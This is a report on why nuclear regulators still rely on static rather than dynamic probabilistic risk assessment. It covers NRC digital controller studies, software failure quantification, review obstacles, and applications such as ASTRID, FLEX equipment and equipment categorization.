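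They doubt that a plant model would add much for protection systems, which shut the reactor down or start emergency equipment. Once such a system has acted, they argue, feedback from the plant no longer affects it. This seems reasonable for the period after the system acts, but it doesn't address whether the system acts soon enough, which can depend on how quickly plant conditions are changing.

The simulation also revealed two kinds of scenario that point to possible weaknesses in the controller's design, both of which the plant's own hazard analysis had missed. In one, signals took different amounts of time to arrive. In the other, both computers went into a mode in which each follows the other's output instead of controlling the system. An owner could investigate and correct such weaknesses without knowing their probability. The researchers found them by running the real software with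 failed components, which did not require a model of the steam generator.

### The comparison the NRC did not get

Brookhaven estimated a probability of about 0.1 that the controller would lose automatic control in a year, or roughly 10⁻⁴ in eight hours. The dynamic methods gave a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for a low level during the eight-hour rise in power. The Brookhaven researchers say the results are of the same order of magnitude.

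Most of the remaining difference could come from what each team included. The Ohio State team counted the main valve sticking, which makes up 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ of their result. Brookhaven left out the valve's mechanical failure because an ordinary PRA can easily cover it. Without the stuck valve, the dynamic result falls to about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, very close to Brookhaven's figure.

The match may be a coincidence, because the studies differed in several other ways:

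- **Definition of failure.** Ohio State counted water levels outside the limits, while Brookhaven counted any loss of automatic control, even if an operator could have taken over by hand.
- **Power supply.** Ohio State assumed that the main and backup computers share a power source, as do the small controllers, and losing one of these sources was among the largest contributors to their result. Brookhaven considered this too pessimistic and gave them separate supplies.
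- **Failure data.** The teams appear to have used different failure rates.

The NRC report concludes that comparing the two studies gives no insight into the benefit of including the plant's physics. The comparison was mostly qualitative, and it covered only the rise in power because Brookhaven made it before the Ohio State team had finished. As far as Brookhaven could tell, its list of failure combinations included those the dynamic methods had found, except the ones involving the valves and pump themselves. But it had only Ohio State's most likely combinations to check against.

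So the NRC got two models of the same kind of system, but not the controlled benchmark that the 2006 report had called for. The NRC report on the dynamic methods acknowledges that reviewers had asked for a comparison with traditional methods and that no conclusive results were available.

### The software that neither team could quantify

Both teams left out the failures that most worried their reviewers. The ACRS had followed the two projects from early on. The agenda for the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (2006) lists the dynamic methods in the morning and the traditional ones in the afternoon. At the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (2008), discussion of a draft of Brookhaven's first report turned almost immediately to software.

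George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, complained that readers had to reach page 106 to learn that the study excluded software failures. Mario Bonaca, another member, doubted that analysts could separate hardware from software when working out how a digital system fails. Alan Kuritzky, who managed the project for the NRC, answered that the study was meant to test existing methods and that experts had not agreed on any method for quantifying software failure. He promised to state this exclusion more prominently. The published version, the NRC's *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008), mentions it in the abstract.

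The staff also planned to remove the draft's appendix on the ways software fails because it went beyond the project's scope. Dennis Bley objected because he thought analysts already knew enough to start finding and classifying software failures, even if they could not yet estimate how often each would happen.

Apostolakis went further and questioned whether software has a failure probability in the usual sense. Pumps wear out, and engineers can count how often similar pumps break, but software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs, and people correct its errors when they find them. "I just don't see how we can get there," Apostolakis said of estimating such a probability.

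Two people at the meeting offered ways around this. Apostolakis suggested that a designer might knowingly ignore some extremely unlikely situation, and the probability of software failure would then include the probability of that situation. Sergio Guarro, a consultant to the committee who co-wrote the dynamic study, suggested measuring how much of the range of operating conditions the tests had covered. He said that in space missions lost because of software, the program had often done exactly what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong.

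Brookhaven's final model included software failure, but the researchers assigned it an arbitrary rate, small enough not to hide the contribution from hardware. According to the NRC report, many risk analysts consider software errors that disable several computers at once to be the most important failures in digital systems. A backup computer gives little protection against an error it shares with the main computer.

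Brookhaven estimated that hardware faults would cause about 0.1 failures per year. A shared software error that disabled both computers once in a hundred years would raise the total to about 0.11, and one that did so once a year would raise it to about 1.1. These rates are illustrative, but neither study had the evidence to rule out either of them. By comparison, the two dynamic methods differed by at most about 10 percent once they covered the same failures. Their results differed from Brookhaven's by a factor of about four, but that gap depended largely on whether the model included a valve.

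The hardware data were weak too. Brookhaven found that published failure rates for digital parts varied so widely between sources that it would not use them to support a real decision. It also assumed that 5 percent of failures would disable several identical parts at once, because it had no suitable data. A dynamic model would not have fixed either problem.

The missing data probably limited both projects' risk estimates more than the choice of method did. But leaving out software may also have put the dynamic methods at a disadvantage. If software fails mainly when the plant gets into a situation its designers did not expect, analysts need to know how often such situations arise, and a model that includes the plant could help them estimate that. The Ohio State team cites research for NASA in which combining conventional and dynamic models helped to find design weaknesses in software and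 decide what to test. The team did not know whether this would work for nuclear plants.

At the 2008 meeting, Russ Sydnor of the NRC's research office said the staff were already revising their research plan and shared many of the committee's concerns. Apostolakis wanted a project of at most six months to settle what a software failure probability could mean before the NRC started any more modeling. Brookhaven's 2009 list of further research began with better ways to identify how digital systems and their software fail, followed by methods for estimating how often software fails. It ended with the question of when an analyst also needs to model the plant.

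## Why regulators still decide with static models

In 2019, ten years after the NRC published its two studies of the digital controller, Siu asked when dynamic PRA would reach everyday regulation. The paper is subtitled "Not If But When?", and Siu is a former researcher in dynamic PRA who still supports it. Yet as far as Siu knew, nobody was using the newer tools to support decisions about American plants. (Siu excepts calculations of an accident's off-site effects, which already follow events through time.)

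Siu expected the wider PRA community to take several years to accept dynamic methods but called acceptance inevitable, mostly for nontechnical reasons. Engineers in every field increasingly rely on simulation, students and researchers find dynamic PRA attractive, and many experts in event trees and fault trees are retiring. Siu also worried that top students would avoid the NRC if they saw it as a guardian of the "tried and true".

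These are reasons to expect a change, but they do not show that it would improve decisions. Siu is also less confident than the paper's subtitle suggests, saying that without a strong new push, such as a major industry initiative, the necessary changes in attitude will probably come slowly, if at all.

### A static model of every plant

Siu thinks the success of conventional PRA may be the greatest obstacle. The NRC has its own static model of every operating American plant, 67 in all (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*). The models share conventions and data sources, and all run in SAPHIRE. When equipment fails at a plant, an NRC analyst can enter the failure in that plant's model and estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage.

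Even static models take a lot of upkeep. The staff were updating six of the 67 models a year and working to double that. At six a year, each model would be updated about once every 11 years. Only 23 covered fires. Simulator-coupled models would also require maintaining a reactor-code model for each plant and having people who understand both kinds of model.

Siu says developers need to show that a dynamic tool adds something to decisions already informed by static results, and that its resource needs are acceptable. Many PRA specialists doubt that it adds anything because past demonstrations did not persuade them. The cases described so far partly support their doubt. The fivefold correction at Zion would have changed the plant's total CDF by less than 1 percent, and the 23 percent difference in the Idaho blackout study came partly from different inputs.

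Supporters can answer that nobody has funded a proper test of dynamic PRA. Siu describes a "Catch 22" in which agencies with short-term needs do not fund the method steadily, so universities work on very small budgets and produce academic demonstrations. These do not interest the agencies, which also have static tools to maintain. Siu hoped that larger investments by the US Department of Energy, which funds Idaho's work, might end this cycle.

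Because of this circle, the lack of applications is weaker evidence against dynamic PRA than it seems. But the two controller studies and the Idaho comparison showed that money alone does not produce a convincing test, and better-designed comparisons might have cost little more.

Developers' priorities are part of the problem. In the lecture *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC*, Siu (2020) listed several obstacles, including cost, cultural resistance, and the conflict between advancing the technology and solving a user's problem. The 2019 paper urges developers to choose problems that matter to decisions over the hardest technical ones, and to specify and test their software as a product.

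This literature contains few cost figures. *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry*, a 2021 review by Wiltbank and Palmer that the NRC helped fund, reports that one Idaho analysis needed three workstations and about two million physics simulations. That analysis appears to be the earthquake and flooding study described earlier, which covered only four sequences. The review does not say how long the simulations ran or how many people worked on them.

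Three workstations cost little compared with the salaries of the people who build and check such a model, so staff time is probably the more important cost. Siu gives no figure for it, nor do the Idaho blackout team or the Ohio State team. Wiltbank and Palmer warn that private companies may lack the computing power of universities and national laboratories, and that analysts can struggle to interpret results with hundreds of thousands of branches.

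### What a reviewer would have to check

Siu writes more about how hard a dynamic PRA is to review than about its cost. An owner who submits one asks the NRC's staff to trust a large simulation that they did not build, and Siu describes how it could mislead them.

Good input data for a detailed model may not exist. Such a model requires data on how equipment fails in accident conditions, how long staff take to perform actions that nobody has timed, and what operators conclude from the signals they see. Static models have similar gaps, but a dynamic model may be more sensitive to them. Siu recommends identifying the inputs that affect the result most and examining the evidence for those.

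Poorly known inputs should have wide probability distributions, but random draws from a wide distribution sometimes fall outside the range in which part of the model is valid. Drawing related inputs independently can also produce physically impossible combinations. For example, heat transfer and friction both depend on the properties of the same fluid, so they should vary together. Siu thought developers had paid little attention to this dependence. Siu recommended that reviewers check whether the software detects invalid inputs, and suggested a separate tool for testing the input data.

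Analysts who use a reactor code to set a time limit in a static model can run into the same problems. But they may need only a few runs and can look at each one, which nobody can do for two million runs.

Some runs never finish because the code gets stuck. One workaround is to stop the run and count it as a plant failure. When real failures are rare, a few stuck runs can then dominate the result, even though the workaround seems cautious. The Idaho blackout simulations gave a core damage probability of 0.0154. If 1 percent of the runs had got stuck and the team had counted them as core damage, the result would have risen by nearly two thirds, to about 0.025. Siu says developers know about the problem, and asks reviewers to consider whether the workaround affects the conclusions. Reviewers could check this quite easily if the applicant reported the number of stuck runs and recalculated the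 result with all of them counted as successes.

To save computing time, developers may replace the reactor code with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, such as a neural network. Siu expects many surrogates to be so complex that reviewers can only feed in inputs and check the outputs. But that test can miss important errors. A reviewer who compared Park and colleagues' neural network with their engineering rules on 10,000 random scenarios could easily see no difference, even though the network nearly tripled the estimated risk. Testing the surrogate near the boundary between success and core damage would be more effective.

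Random sampling can also miss rare events. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about an 82 percent chance of never appearing in 20,000 ordinary random runs. Two methods address this well. A dynamic event tree gives an event its own branch however unlikely it is, and importance sampling draws rare events more often and then corrects the probabilities.

Neither technique can find an event that is missing from the model. Siu mentions a worker who broke a gas line by stepping on it to reach something higher up, causing an explosion and a fire. At another plant, operators shut down a reactor after losing contact with a diver who was inspecting pipes for the unit next door. A simulation without gas lines or divers would never produce these events. Static models, however, often estimate shared failures from operating records, which include causes that nobody predicted. Siu suggests that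 reviewers search the same records for events that the simulation could not produce.

Reviewers also lose a convenient summary. A static PRA produces a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. The small fictitious plant described earlier has only five. Each diesel can fail to start or fail while running, which gives four pairs, and the fifth is the shared cause. All five also require the grid to return too late. A reviewer can read the list and object to any entry. Analysts find it hard to identify the main contributors to risk in a dynamic PRA partly because they lack such a list, according to *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026), an overview of work by the Nuclear Energy Agency's PRA experts.

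Developers respond with software that groups similar scenarios, as Ohio State did with its blackout simulations. But Siu points out that grouping can put a rare, severe scenario among common, mild ones, where a reviewer may overlook it.

The output can also look more certain than it is. Idaho researchers have produced animations of floods reaching a plant. Siu warns that such images suggest great precision and may make a flood seem more important than a less dramatic cause, such as a worker who forgets to reset a system after testing it. For this and most of the other problems, Siu proposes giving reviewers a tool for changing the assumptions and seeing how the results change, perhaps a simplified version of the applicant's model.

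Critics also object that nobody has validated dynamic PRA. Siu replies that nobody has validated conventional PRA in the traditional sense either, for similar reasons. For reactor codes, regulators decide only whether a code is acceptable for a specified use, and Siu proposes the same for dynamic PRA. It seems fair not to hold dynamic models to a standard that static ones have never met, but Siu's answer does not tell reviewers how to judge the first application.

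The objections about stuck runs, surrogates and unreadable output apply mainly to simulator-coupled models. A small Markov chain has few inputs, and a reviewer can recalculate its results. The NRC has already accepted some calculations of this simpler kind in SAPHIRE, its risk software, which corrects static blackout results for the timing of failures and repairs. That correction needs no new plant model and doesn't change the list of failure combinations.

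### What the standards allow

US law requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where possible. The PRA standards come from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. Coyne explains that Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's guide to when a PRA is acceptable, combines these standards with the NRC staff's positions and with peer review, in which other PRA specialists check the model against the standard.

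Because of peer review, NRC staff do not have to re-examine the whole PRA when a plant owner submits a request. They concentrate on the parts that the peer reviewers found did not meet the standard, if those parts matter to the request, and on the assumptions and uncertainties most important to the decision.

This arrangement favors established methods without prohibiting new ones. Peer reviewers of a static PRA have detailed requirements and years of precedent. In 2019, Siu found no standard for dynamic PRA. Without one, peer reviewers would have to decide for themselves how finely an analyst must divide the crew's response time, a choice that changed the estimate at Zion by a factor of up to 23.5, and settle other questions like it. The NRC's staff would probably have to repeat much of that work before relying on the answers.

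Dynamic methods have had a clearer formal route to acceptance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. The 2013 trial version of the PRA standard for these reactors explicitly allowed methods other than event trees and fault trees if they met the same requirements. The societies have since issued a full standard, which the NRC has endorsed for trial use, with clarifications and qualifications. But the applicant still has to show that an unfamiliar method meets requirements that reviewers are used to applying to event trees.

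Dang and colleagues report that potential applicants and reviewers both see uncertainty about the review process as a significant hurdle. They do not know what criteria a dynamic PRA would have to meet, how long the review would take or what resources it would need. An owner whose static PRA already supports the request has little reason to submit a dynamic one. Even an owner whose static model overstates the risk might do better to add a few branches to it than to be the first to apply with a new method.

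### The NRC's research since 2008

The NRC's advisers have long wanted it to keep developing its methods. *Advanced PRA Methods R&D Plan Assessment*, a Sandia National Laboratories report (LaChance, Bixler and colleagues, 2008), quotes the ACRS as saying it was essential that the NRC "not allow development of PRA methods to stagnate". In 2019, Siu made the modest request that the NRC give some staff time to follow the field, encourage it publicly, join cooperative projects and write a long-term plan for advanced PRA methods.

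As part of a program for small research projects, the NRC carried out a Dynamic PRA Study, which Coyne lists as complete in October 2024. The study included literature surveys, workshops and a trial of one dynamic tool on a reactor problem. In November 2023, the NRC also hosted the NEA's *International Workshop on Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. Michelle Gonzalez of the NRC chaired the workshop, with Tanja Eraerds of GRS as co-chair. It drew 70 experts and included 24 presentations, according to the NEA's *Discussing dynamic probabilistic safety assessment and its role in risk-informed decision making*.

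These efforts were small compared with the NRC's study of the full range of accident risks at one site, including reactor accidents, spent fuel and off-site effects. Nearly 100 NRC staff worked on that study, with help from national laboratories and contractors. Coyne describes research on advancing PRA methods in general as a smaller part of the NRC's risk work.

The NRC has also tried to make static PRA more realistic by improving its inputs. It and the Electric Power Research Institute studied explosive electrical faults in switchgear and similar equipment, testing full-size equipment and using the results to update the guidance on how far the damage spreads. In September 2025, the NRC announced a public workshop on realism in PRA (*NRC to hold workshop on improving realism in probabilistic risk assessment*, Nuclear News, 2025). Better data, such as these test results, can go straight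 into existing models, so the NRC doesn't need a new review process to benefit from it.

### A threshold for a risk that changes

Even if an applicant overcomes all these difficulties and submits a sound dynamic PRA, the NRC's main thresholds for judging the result apply to CDF, a single yearly average.

This is no obstacle for most of the dynamic studies described so far, which simulated accidents in time but added up the results into a CDF or a CCDP. The mismatch arises when analysts also model the months of operation before the accident, as *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation* (Kee and Cheng, 2026) proposes. The simulation moves from event to event as equipment breaks, workers test and repair it, and storms or other disturbances arrive at random times. It counts an accident when a disturbance arrives while the plant cannot respond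 to it.

The result is a distribution of times until an accident and a risk that rises and falls with the plant's condition. Kee and Cheng say that core damage frequency cannot represent this information, though it is not inaccurate, and they call a single threshold "ill-posed" for this kind of risk measure. They suggest limiting the probability of an accident over a fixed period, or how high the risk may rise and for how long.

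An average accident rate can hide short periods of higher risk. Suppose two plants both average 10⁻⁵ accidents per year. Plant A's rate is constant, while Plant B's is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year for 50 weeks and 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ per year for the two weeks when an important pump is out of service.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Highest rate per year | 10⁻⁵ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
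| Share of the year's risk in the worst two weeks | 4% | 52% |

A limit on CDF treats the plants alike, although the owner of plant B could remove almost half of the risk by avoiding those two weeks. The threshold still works for the question it was meant to answer, however. If λ(t) is the accident rate at time t, the probability of an accident within a period T is

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt),

which for small risks is almost exactly the average rate multiplied by T. One of the proposed criteria, a limit on the probability over a fixed period, would therefore give nearly the same verdict as a limit on the average rate over that period. Only a limit on the height or duration of the peaks would tell the plants apart.

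The NRC already uses static models to assess temporary increases in risk. Its precursor program calculates how much a degraded condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and counts the condition as a precursor if the increase is at least 10⁻⁶. If a broken pump caused plant B's two weeks of higher risk, the increase would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, enough to qualify. To calculate it, the analyst changes the state of the pump in the static model and multiplies the resulting increase in core damage frequency by the duration. Wiltbank and Palmer also mention an industry program in which owners recalculate risk as plant conditions change.

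Kee and Cheng have a stronger case where risk depends on the order of failures, tests and repairs. They argue that workers usually find a shared defect during testing and correct it before an accident, so static models may overestimate how often it disables several components at once. This is plausible, but their paper has no plant calculation showing how large the effect is. Their method also needs data on how well repairs work, and ordinary simulation is slow because accidents are rare. Estimating a CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year to within about 10 percent this way would take about 100 simulated accidents, or ten million years of simulated operation. They propose more efficient sampling as future work.

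Some changes to the NRC's rules could favor static models, while others could favor time-based ones. The proposal that the ACRS reviewed in July 2026 would make fixed thresholds more important, because owners could use them to approve some changes themselves. Owners would then need calculations that the NRC will accept afterward, which favors a familiar method. Kee and Cheng hope that Part 53, a framework of rules meant to cover any reactor technology, will favor time-based models through its emphasis on how a plant performs over time. The NRC was still developing Part 53 when Coyne wrote in 2024.

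New reactors might require a different risk measure anyway. In a high-temperature gas reactor, overheating fuel releases radioactive material gradually, and Siu notes that specialists have argued over what "core damage" would mean there. The NRC is studying measures that could supplement or replace CDF for advanced reactors. A PRA of such a reactor would need these measures whether it was static or dynamic.

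### Spain and Germany

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), has supported dynamic PRA for longer and more steadily than most funding agencies. Siu treats the CSN's long collaboration with the Technical University of Madrid as an exception to the "Catch 22". The first publications date from about 1994, and one of the early leaders, J. M. Izquierdo, worked at the CSN. The CSN has used the method to check success criteria, for example by studying how different pipe breaks behave within a single size category of a conventional PRA. The same kind of grouping produced the fivefold difference at Zion.

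Having such researchers on its staff may also help the CSN with review, since they know how these models go wrong. According to Dang and colleagues, the CSN hosted an international workshop in 2025 on uncertainty in new kinds of risk analysis. The NEA's *Advancing the treatment of uncertainties in risk analysis*, which appears to describe the same event, lists the role of dynamic PRA among its topics.

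In Germany, the main supporter of dynamic assessment is GRS, which gives technical advice to regulators but does not license plants. Its program MCDET, in use since at least 2006, combines random sampling with dynamic event trees. In one study that Wiltbank and Palmer describe, GRS researchers generated 50 such trees for a total loss of power at a large pressurized water reactor. The trees gave probability distributions for quantities such as pressure and temperature throughout the accident, which a static tree does not provide.

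Judging by these examples, both countries still need static models despite long support for dynamic methods. The CSN's checks test the assumptions of conventional PRAs, and in its 2024 comparison of methods, GRS suggested transferring dynamic findings into static models. In the 2020 lecture, Siu summed up the state of dynamic PRA as demonstrations in the United States and "some applications" abroad.

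Dang and colleagues are insiders; Dang co-wrote the Zion studies, and Roewekamp works at GRS. They count at least eight dynamic tools with published case studies and say that these studies have produced insights less evident in static PRAs. Yet their working group plans next to write a paper on the state of the field and run a benchmark on how to extract useful conclusions from the tools' output. For the longer term, it recommends a pilot case in which a regulator would review a real request based on a dynamic PRA. Unlike another demonstration by researchers, such a pilot could show applicants which criteria a regulator applies and how much staff time the review takes.

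## Reactor design, emergency equipment and plant security: decisions that used dynamic models

A design team can use a dynamic model to compare options without asking a regulator to approve the model, which avoids most of the obstacles to using one in licensing. Siu knew of a few advanced reactor designs that dynamic models had apparently supported, some in the early 1980s. The most recent was ASTRID, a French design for a sodium-cooled reactor.

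### Decay heat in the ASTRID design

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down because its radioactive material continues to decay. If all the systems that remove this decay heat failed for long enough, the structures supporting ASTRID's core could give way. The designers wanted to show that they had "practically eliminated" this accident, meaning that it was either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

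The accident would develop slowly because the large mass of sodium takes a long time to heat up and the fuel produces less heat as time passes, so staff may have days or weeks to repair equipment. Aubert, Baude and colleagues (2018) report in *Implementation of probabilistic assessments to support the ASTRID decay heat removal systems* that the project had used static models since 2012 to assess design choices. These models covered only one week and did not account for repairs, so the project was developing dynamic models for the later safety demonstration. Siu reports that a dynamic tool from the French utility EDF was also supporting early design work, but the static models had the clearest influence on design choices. In 2019 France shelved its plans to build ASTRID, so no regulator had to decide whether to license the plant based on the dynamic results.

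A later comparison by Döderlein, Ihara and colleagues (2024) shows what the dynamic models would have changed. In *Benchmark on dynamic PRA with simplified decay heat removal system model*, they applied a French and a Japanese dynamic code to a simplified version of ASTRID's decay heat removal. The simplified version had two cooling systems, each with two trains (parallel sets of equipment). One system used pumps, and the other removed heat from the reactor vessel by radiation and natural circulation. Cooling counted as failed if the average sodium temperature exceeded 650°C.

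The static model translated that limit into equipment requirements.

| Time after shutdown | Minimum equipment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30 hours | One pumped train |
| 30 to 102 hours | One pumped train or both vessel-cooling trains |
| 102 to 1,000 hours | Any one train |

It counted any breach of these requirements as a failure and assumed, as static analyses usually do, that equipment failing partway through a period had failed at its start. The dynamic codes calculated the sodium temperature instead.

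| Calculation | French team | Japanese team |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dynamic, no repairs | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dynamic, with repairs | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Calculating the temperature roughly halved the failure probability, and allowing repairs lowered it by another 25 to 34 percent, for a total reduction of about 64 percent. Both methods used the same failure data, so the first reduction came from how they treated time.

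A finer static model could probably have found much of that first reduction. Without repairs, the four trains can only fail, so an analyst could use the temperature calculation to find how long the sodium stays below 650°C after each failure, then divide the accident into more periods. Repairs are harder to put in a tree, because trains can return to service and fail again, and the temperature depends on everything that has happened so far.

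Repairs helped less than the designers might have hoped, because most of the remaining failures involved parts that staff could not replace in time. These failures included leaks in the heat exchangers inside the vessel and faults that let sodium freeze in the pipes. Preventing such failures may therefore help more than speeding up repairs.

However, the 64 percent figure does not apply to the real design, because Döderlein and colleagues left out a third cooling system and chose the 1,000-hour period to amplify the effects of dynamics rather than basing it on a safety study.

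### Why the ASTRID calculations were cheap

The French code simulated roughly 200,000 sequences in about 20 minutes on one processor, or about 0.006 seconds per sequence. If a detailed reactor code took an hour per sequence, it would need about 23 years on the same processor.

The French team could use such simple physics because failure depended on a single average temperature. Their code balances the heat the fuel produces against the heat the working trains remove, using simple formulas for both. It does not have to track steam, pressure and water levels, which a simulation of a pipe break must do.

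The team also saved time by simulating repairs only in sequences that had failed without them. To test a different repair time, they could rerun just those sequences.

The Japanese code took about 15 hours for 1,000 samples because it evaluated very many sequences in each, but it could identify which sequences contributed most to the risk. The French code could not trace a failure to particular equipment. It also took its failure probabilities from static fault trees, so a design team using it would still have to build and maintain the static model.

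The French atomic energy commission (CEA), Japan's atomic energy agency and Japanese companies worked together on the comparison, and Japan's economy ministry supported part of the work. The partners gained two codes whose results they had checked against each other. The comparison itself did not need a regulator's approval.

Other design studies are less clearly dynamic. Hari Prasad, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Studies for Advanced Reactor Using RAVEN*, simulated a loss of power at a 300-megawatt Indian design with only one of its four pairs of cooling condensers available. The metal around the fuel stayed well below 400°C in every run, although the static model had classed condenser failure as unsafe. They call the extra margin valuable for design, but report no design change. Their runs varied physical inputs such as decay heat, but not the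 timing of failures or operator actions. An analyst could make the same correction by relaxing a success criterion in the static model.

Patalano, Apostolakis and Hejzlar (2008) had earlier used repeated simulations to help design a helium-cooled fast reactor, and they too sampled uncertain physics (*Risk-Informed Design Changes in a Passive Decay Heat Removal System*).

### Portable pumps and generators

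In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power and cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. Plant owners elsewhere then bought portable pumps and generators and wrote plans for using them, known as FLEX. Workers have to decide to use a portable pump, then move it into place, connect it and start it, while others may be trying to repair the installed pump. The time each job takes is uncertain, and Siu considers the problem naturally suited to simulation with existing tools.

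A small fictitious example shows what such a model could contribute. Suppose a plant loses all the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew has 90 minutes to restore it. Repairing the installed pump takes 120 minutes on average. Setting up the portable pump takes three steps of 20 minutes each on average. If every duration follows an exponential distribution and they are all independent, the chance that the portable pump is late is

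e^(−4.5) × (1 + 4.5 + 4.5²/2) ≈ 0.17,

where 4.5 is the time limit divided by the average length of a step.

| Arrangement | Probability of missing the limit |
|---|---|
| Two crews, one on each job | 0.08 |
| One crew, portable pump only | 0.17 |
| One crew, 30 minutes on the repair, then the portable pump | 0.33 |
| One crew, repair only | 0.47 |

Spending half an hour on the repair first nearly doubles the chance of failure compared with going straight to the portable pump. An owner could use such results to decide how many workers to keep on site and when they should abandon a repair. If there were more crews and steps, a short event simulation would replace the formula. The reactor code would only have to supply the 90-minute limit, unless the crew's other actions changed that limit.

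París, Queral and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative risk reduction by means of recovery strategies*, studied this accident at a Westinghouse reactor with three cooling loops, using the dynamic method of Spain's regulator, the CSN. They also considered other actions that affect the time available, including stopping the main coolant pumps and starting "feed and bleed", in which the crew injects water into the reactor circuit while letting hot water or steam out. They found that FLEX reduced the risk significantly and that the time needed to install the portable equipment was a key factor in its success.

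The study could help an owner decide where to store a pump or how to train the people who move it. It came too late to inform the original decision to buy the equipment, because the US nuclear industry's guidance on FLEX dates from 2012.

### Estimating the benefit of FLEX with a static model

Researchers at the Technical University of Madrid, including one who had worked on the dynamic study, later estimated the benefit of FLEX with an ordinary static model. *Risk Reduction by Means of FLEX Strategies in Pressurized Water Reactors* (Courtin, Queral and García-Herranz, 2023) reports that FLEX lowered the CDF for accidents starting inside the plant from 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a reduction of 89 percent.

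In their model, adding water to the steam generators or refilling the emergency water tank each cut the CDF by about half on its own. Both strategies could use the plant's installed diesel fire pump as well as portable equipment. Measures to maintain the electricity supply, including the portable generator, cut the CDF by only 0.1 percent. The generator could matter much more in a long blackout after an earthquake or flood, which the model did not cover.

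These results depend heavily on how often workers fail to get the equipment running. For a portable generator, the published estimates that Courtin and colleagues collected range from about 0.3 percent to 81 percent. Simulation could help narrow that range if analysts had good data on how long each step takes.

Idaho National Laboratory used EMRALD, its tool for simulating events and tasks over time, in two studies of how often workers would fail to move and connect a generator. The studies estimated 5 percent and 7.4 percent. Courtin and colleagues obtained 4.7 percent by adapting a conventional method for estimating human error. The agreement does not show that any of these figures is right. However, a plant owner could replace 4.7 percent with 7.4 percent in a static model in a few minutes, without simulating the rest of the accident.

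The CSN funded the static study, and its staff took part in the dynamic one. It gained a way to check what plant owners tell it, which Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues (2016) describe as the purpose of its dynamic tools in *CSN Experience in the Development and Application of a Computer Platform*. They first used the method to study emergency procedures for a tube rupture at the José Cabrera plant, which was unusual in having only one steam generator. That study was closer to a real decision than most demonstrations, because a regulator was examining the procedures of an actual plant. It also avoided the usual difficulty of getting a dynamic model approved, since the regulator had chosen the method.

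For wider oversight, the CSN has also developed a standardized static model with the Madrid university, as Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues (2022) describe in *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*. Similarly, the American regulator added FLEX to all 71 static plant models it had at the time.

### Security staffing

Simulation might save an owner money more directly by showing that a plant needs fewer guards. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time guards, allowing for leave and training. If each guard costs $120,000 a year (an illustrative figure), removing one post saves about $600,000 a year, so a $1 million model would pay for itself in under two years. By contrast, a lower risk estimate for a pipe break benefits the owner financially only if it allows another change, such as raising the reactor's power.

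Whether a plant can manage with fewer guards depends partly on how quickly guards reach their positions and attackers reach their target, so it makes sense to model both over time. Siu reports that simulations of this general kind have informed decisions about crew sizes on advanced warships. In 2019, however, Siu described their use for guards at nuclear plants only as a proposal, and named no plant that had changed its staffing or saved money. EMRALD's use for portable equipment is not evidence of either result for guards.

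The owner would pay for the guards and keep any savings, so it has a good reason to pay for the model too. An American owner can change its security plan without the NRC's prior approval only if the change does not make the plan less effective. So besides modeling the savings from a smaller force, the owner would have to show that the force protects the plant as well as before.

### Which equipment needs the strictest quality requirements?

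Nuclear plants pay more for equipment that must meet special quality requirements. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets owners relax many of these requirements for safety equipment that contributes little to safety. Owners decide which equipment qualifies partly from importance measures in their PRA. A dynamic model that changed whether a component qualifies could therefore change what the owner spends on it.

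Mandelli, Parisi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-Informed Analysis of Commercial Nuclear Reactors*, took a first step toward testing this by comparing a static model with simulations of a very large pipe break at a reactor with three cooling loops. Given the break, the probability of core damage was 8.13 × 10⁻³ in the static model and 8.24 × 10⁻³ in the dynamic one. The pumps that inject and recirculate water at low pressure were equally important in both models, and only the accumulator tanks were less important in the dynamic one.

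The change came from the static model's success criterion, which assumed that the core would be damaged unless both accumulators worked. In the simulations, the low-pressure pumps could prevent damage even if both accumulators failed.

Mandelli and colleagues also ran six ordinary reactor-code calculations, with zero, one or two accumulators and one or two trains of low-pressure pumps. None ended in core damage. Even with no accumulators and only one train of pumps, the fuel cladding temperature peaked at 1,219 kelvin, 258 kelvin below the limit. These six runs were enough to show that the criterion was too strict for this break, so an analyst could have corrected the static tree without random sampling.

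Whether the correction would change a component's category depends on the rest of the plant. Risk achievement worth, a common measure, is the CDF with a component assumed to have failed, divided by the normal CDF. Under the American PRA standard, a component with a value of at least 2 is significant. If only large breaks were considered, an accumulator would have a value of about 123 in the static model, because its failure would raise the probability of core damage from 0.00813 to 1. In the simulations, its value would be close to 1.

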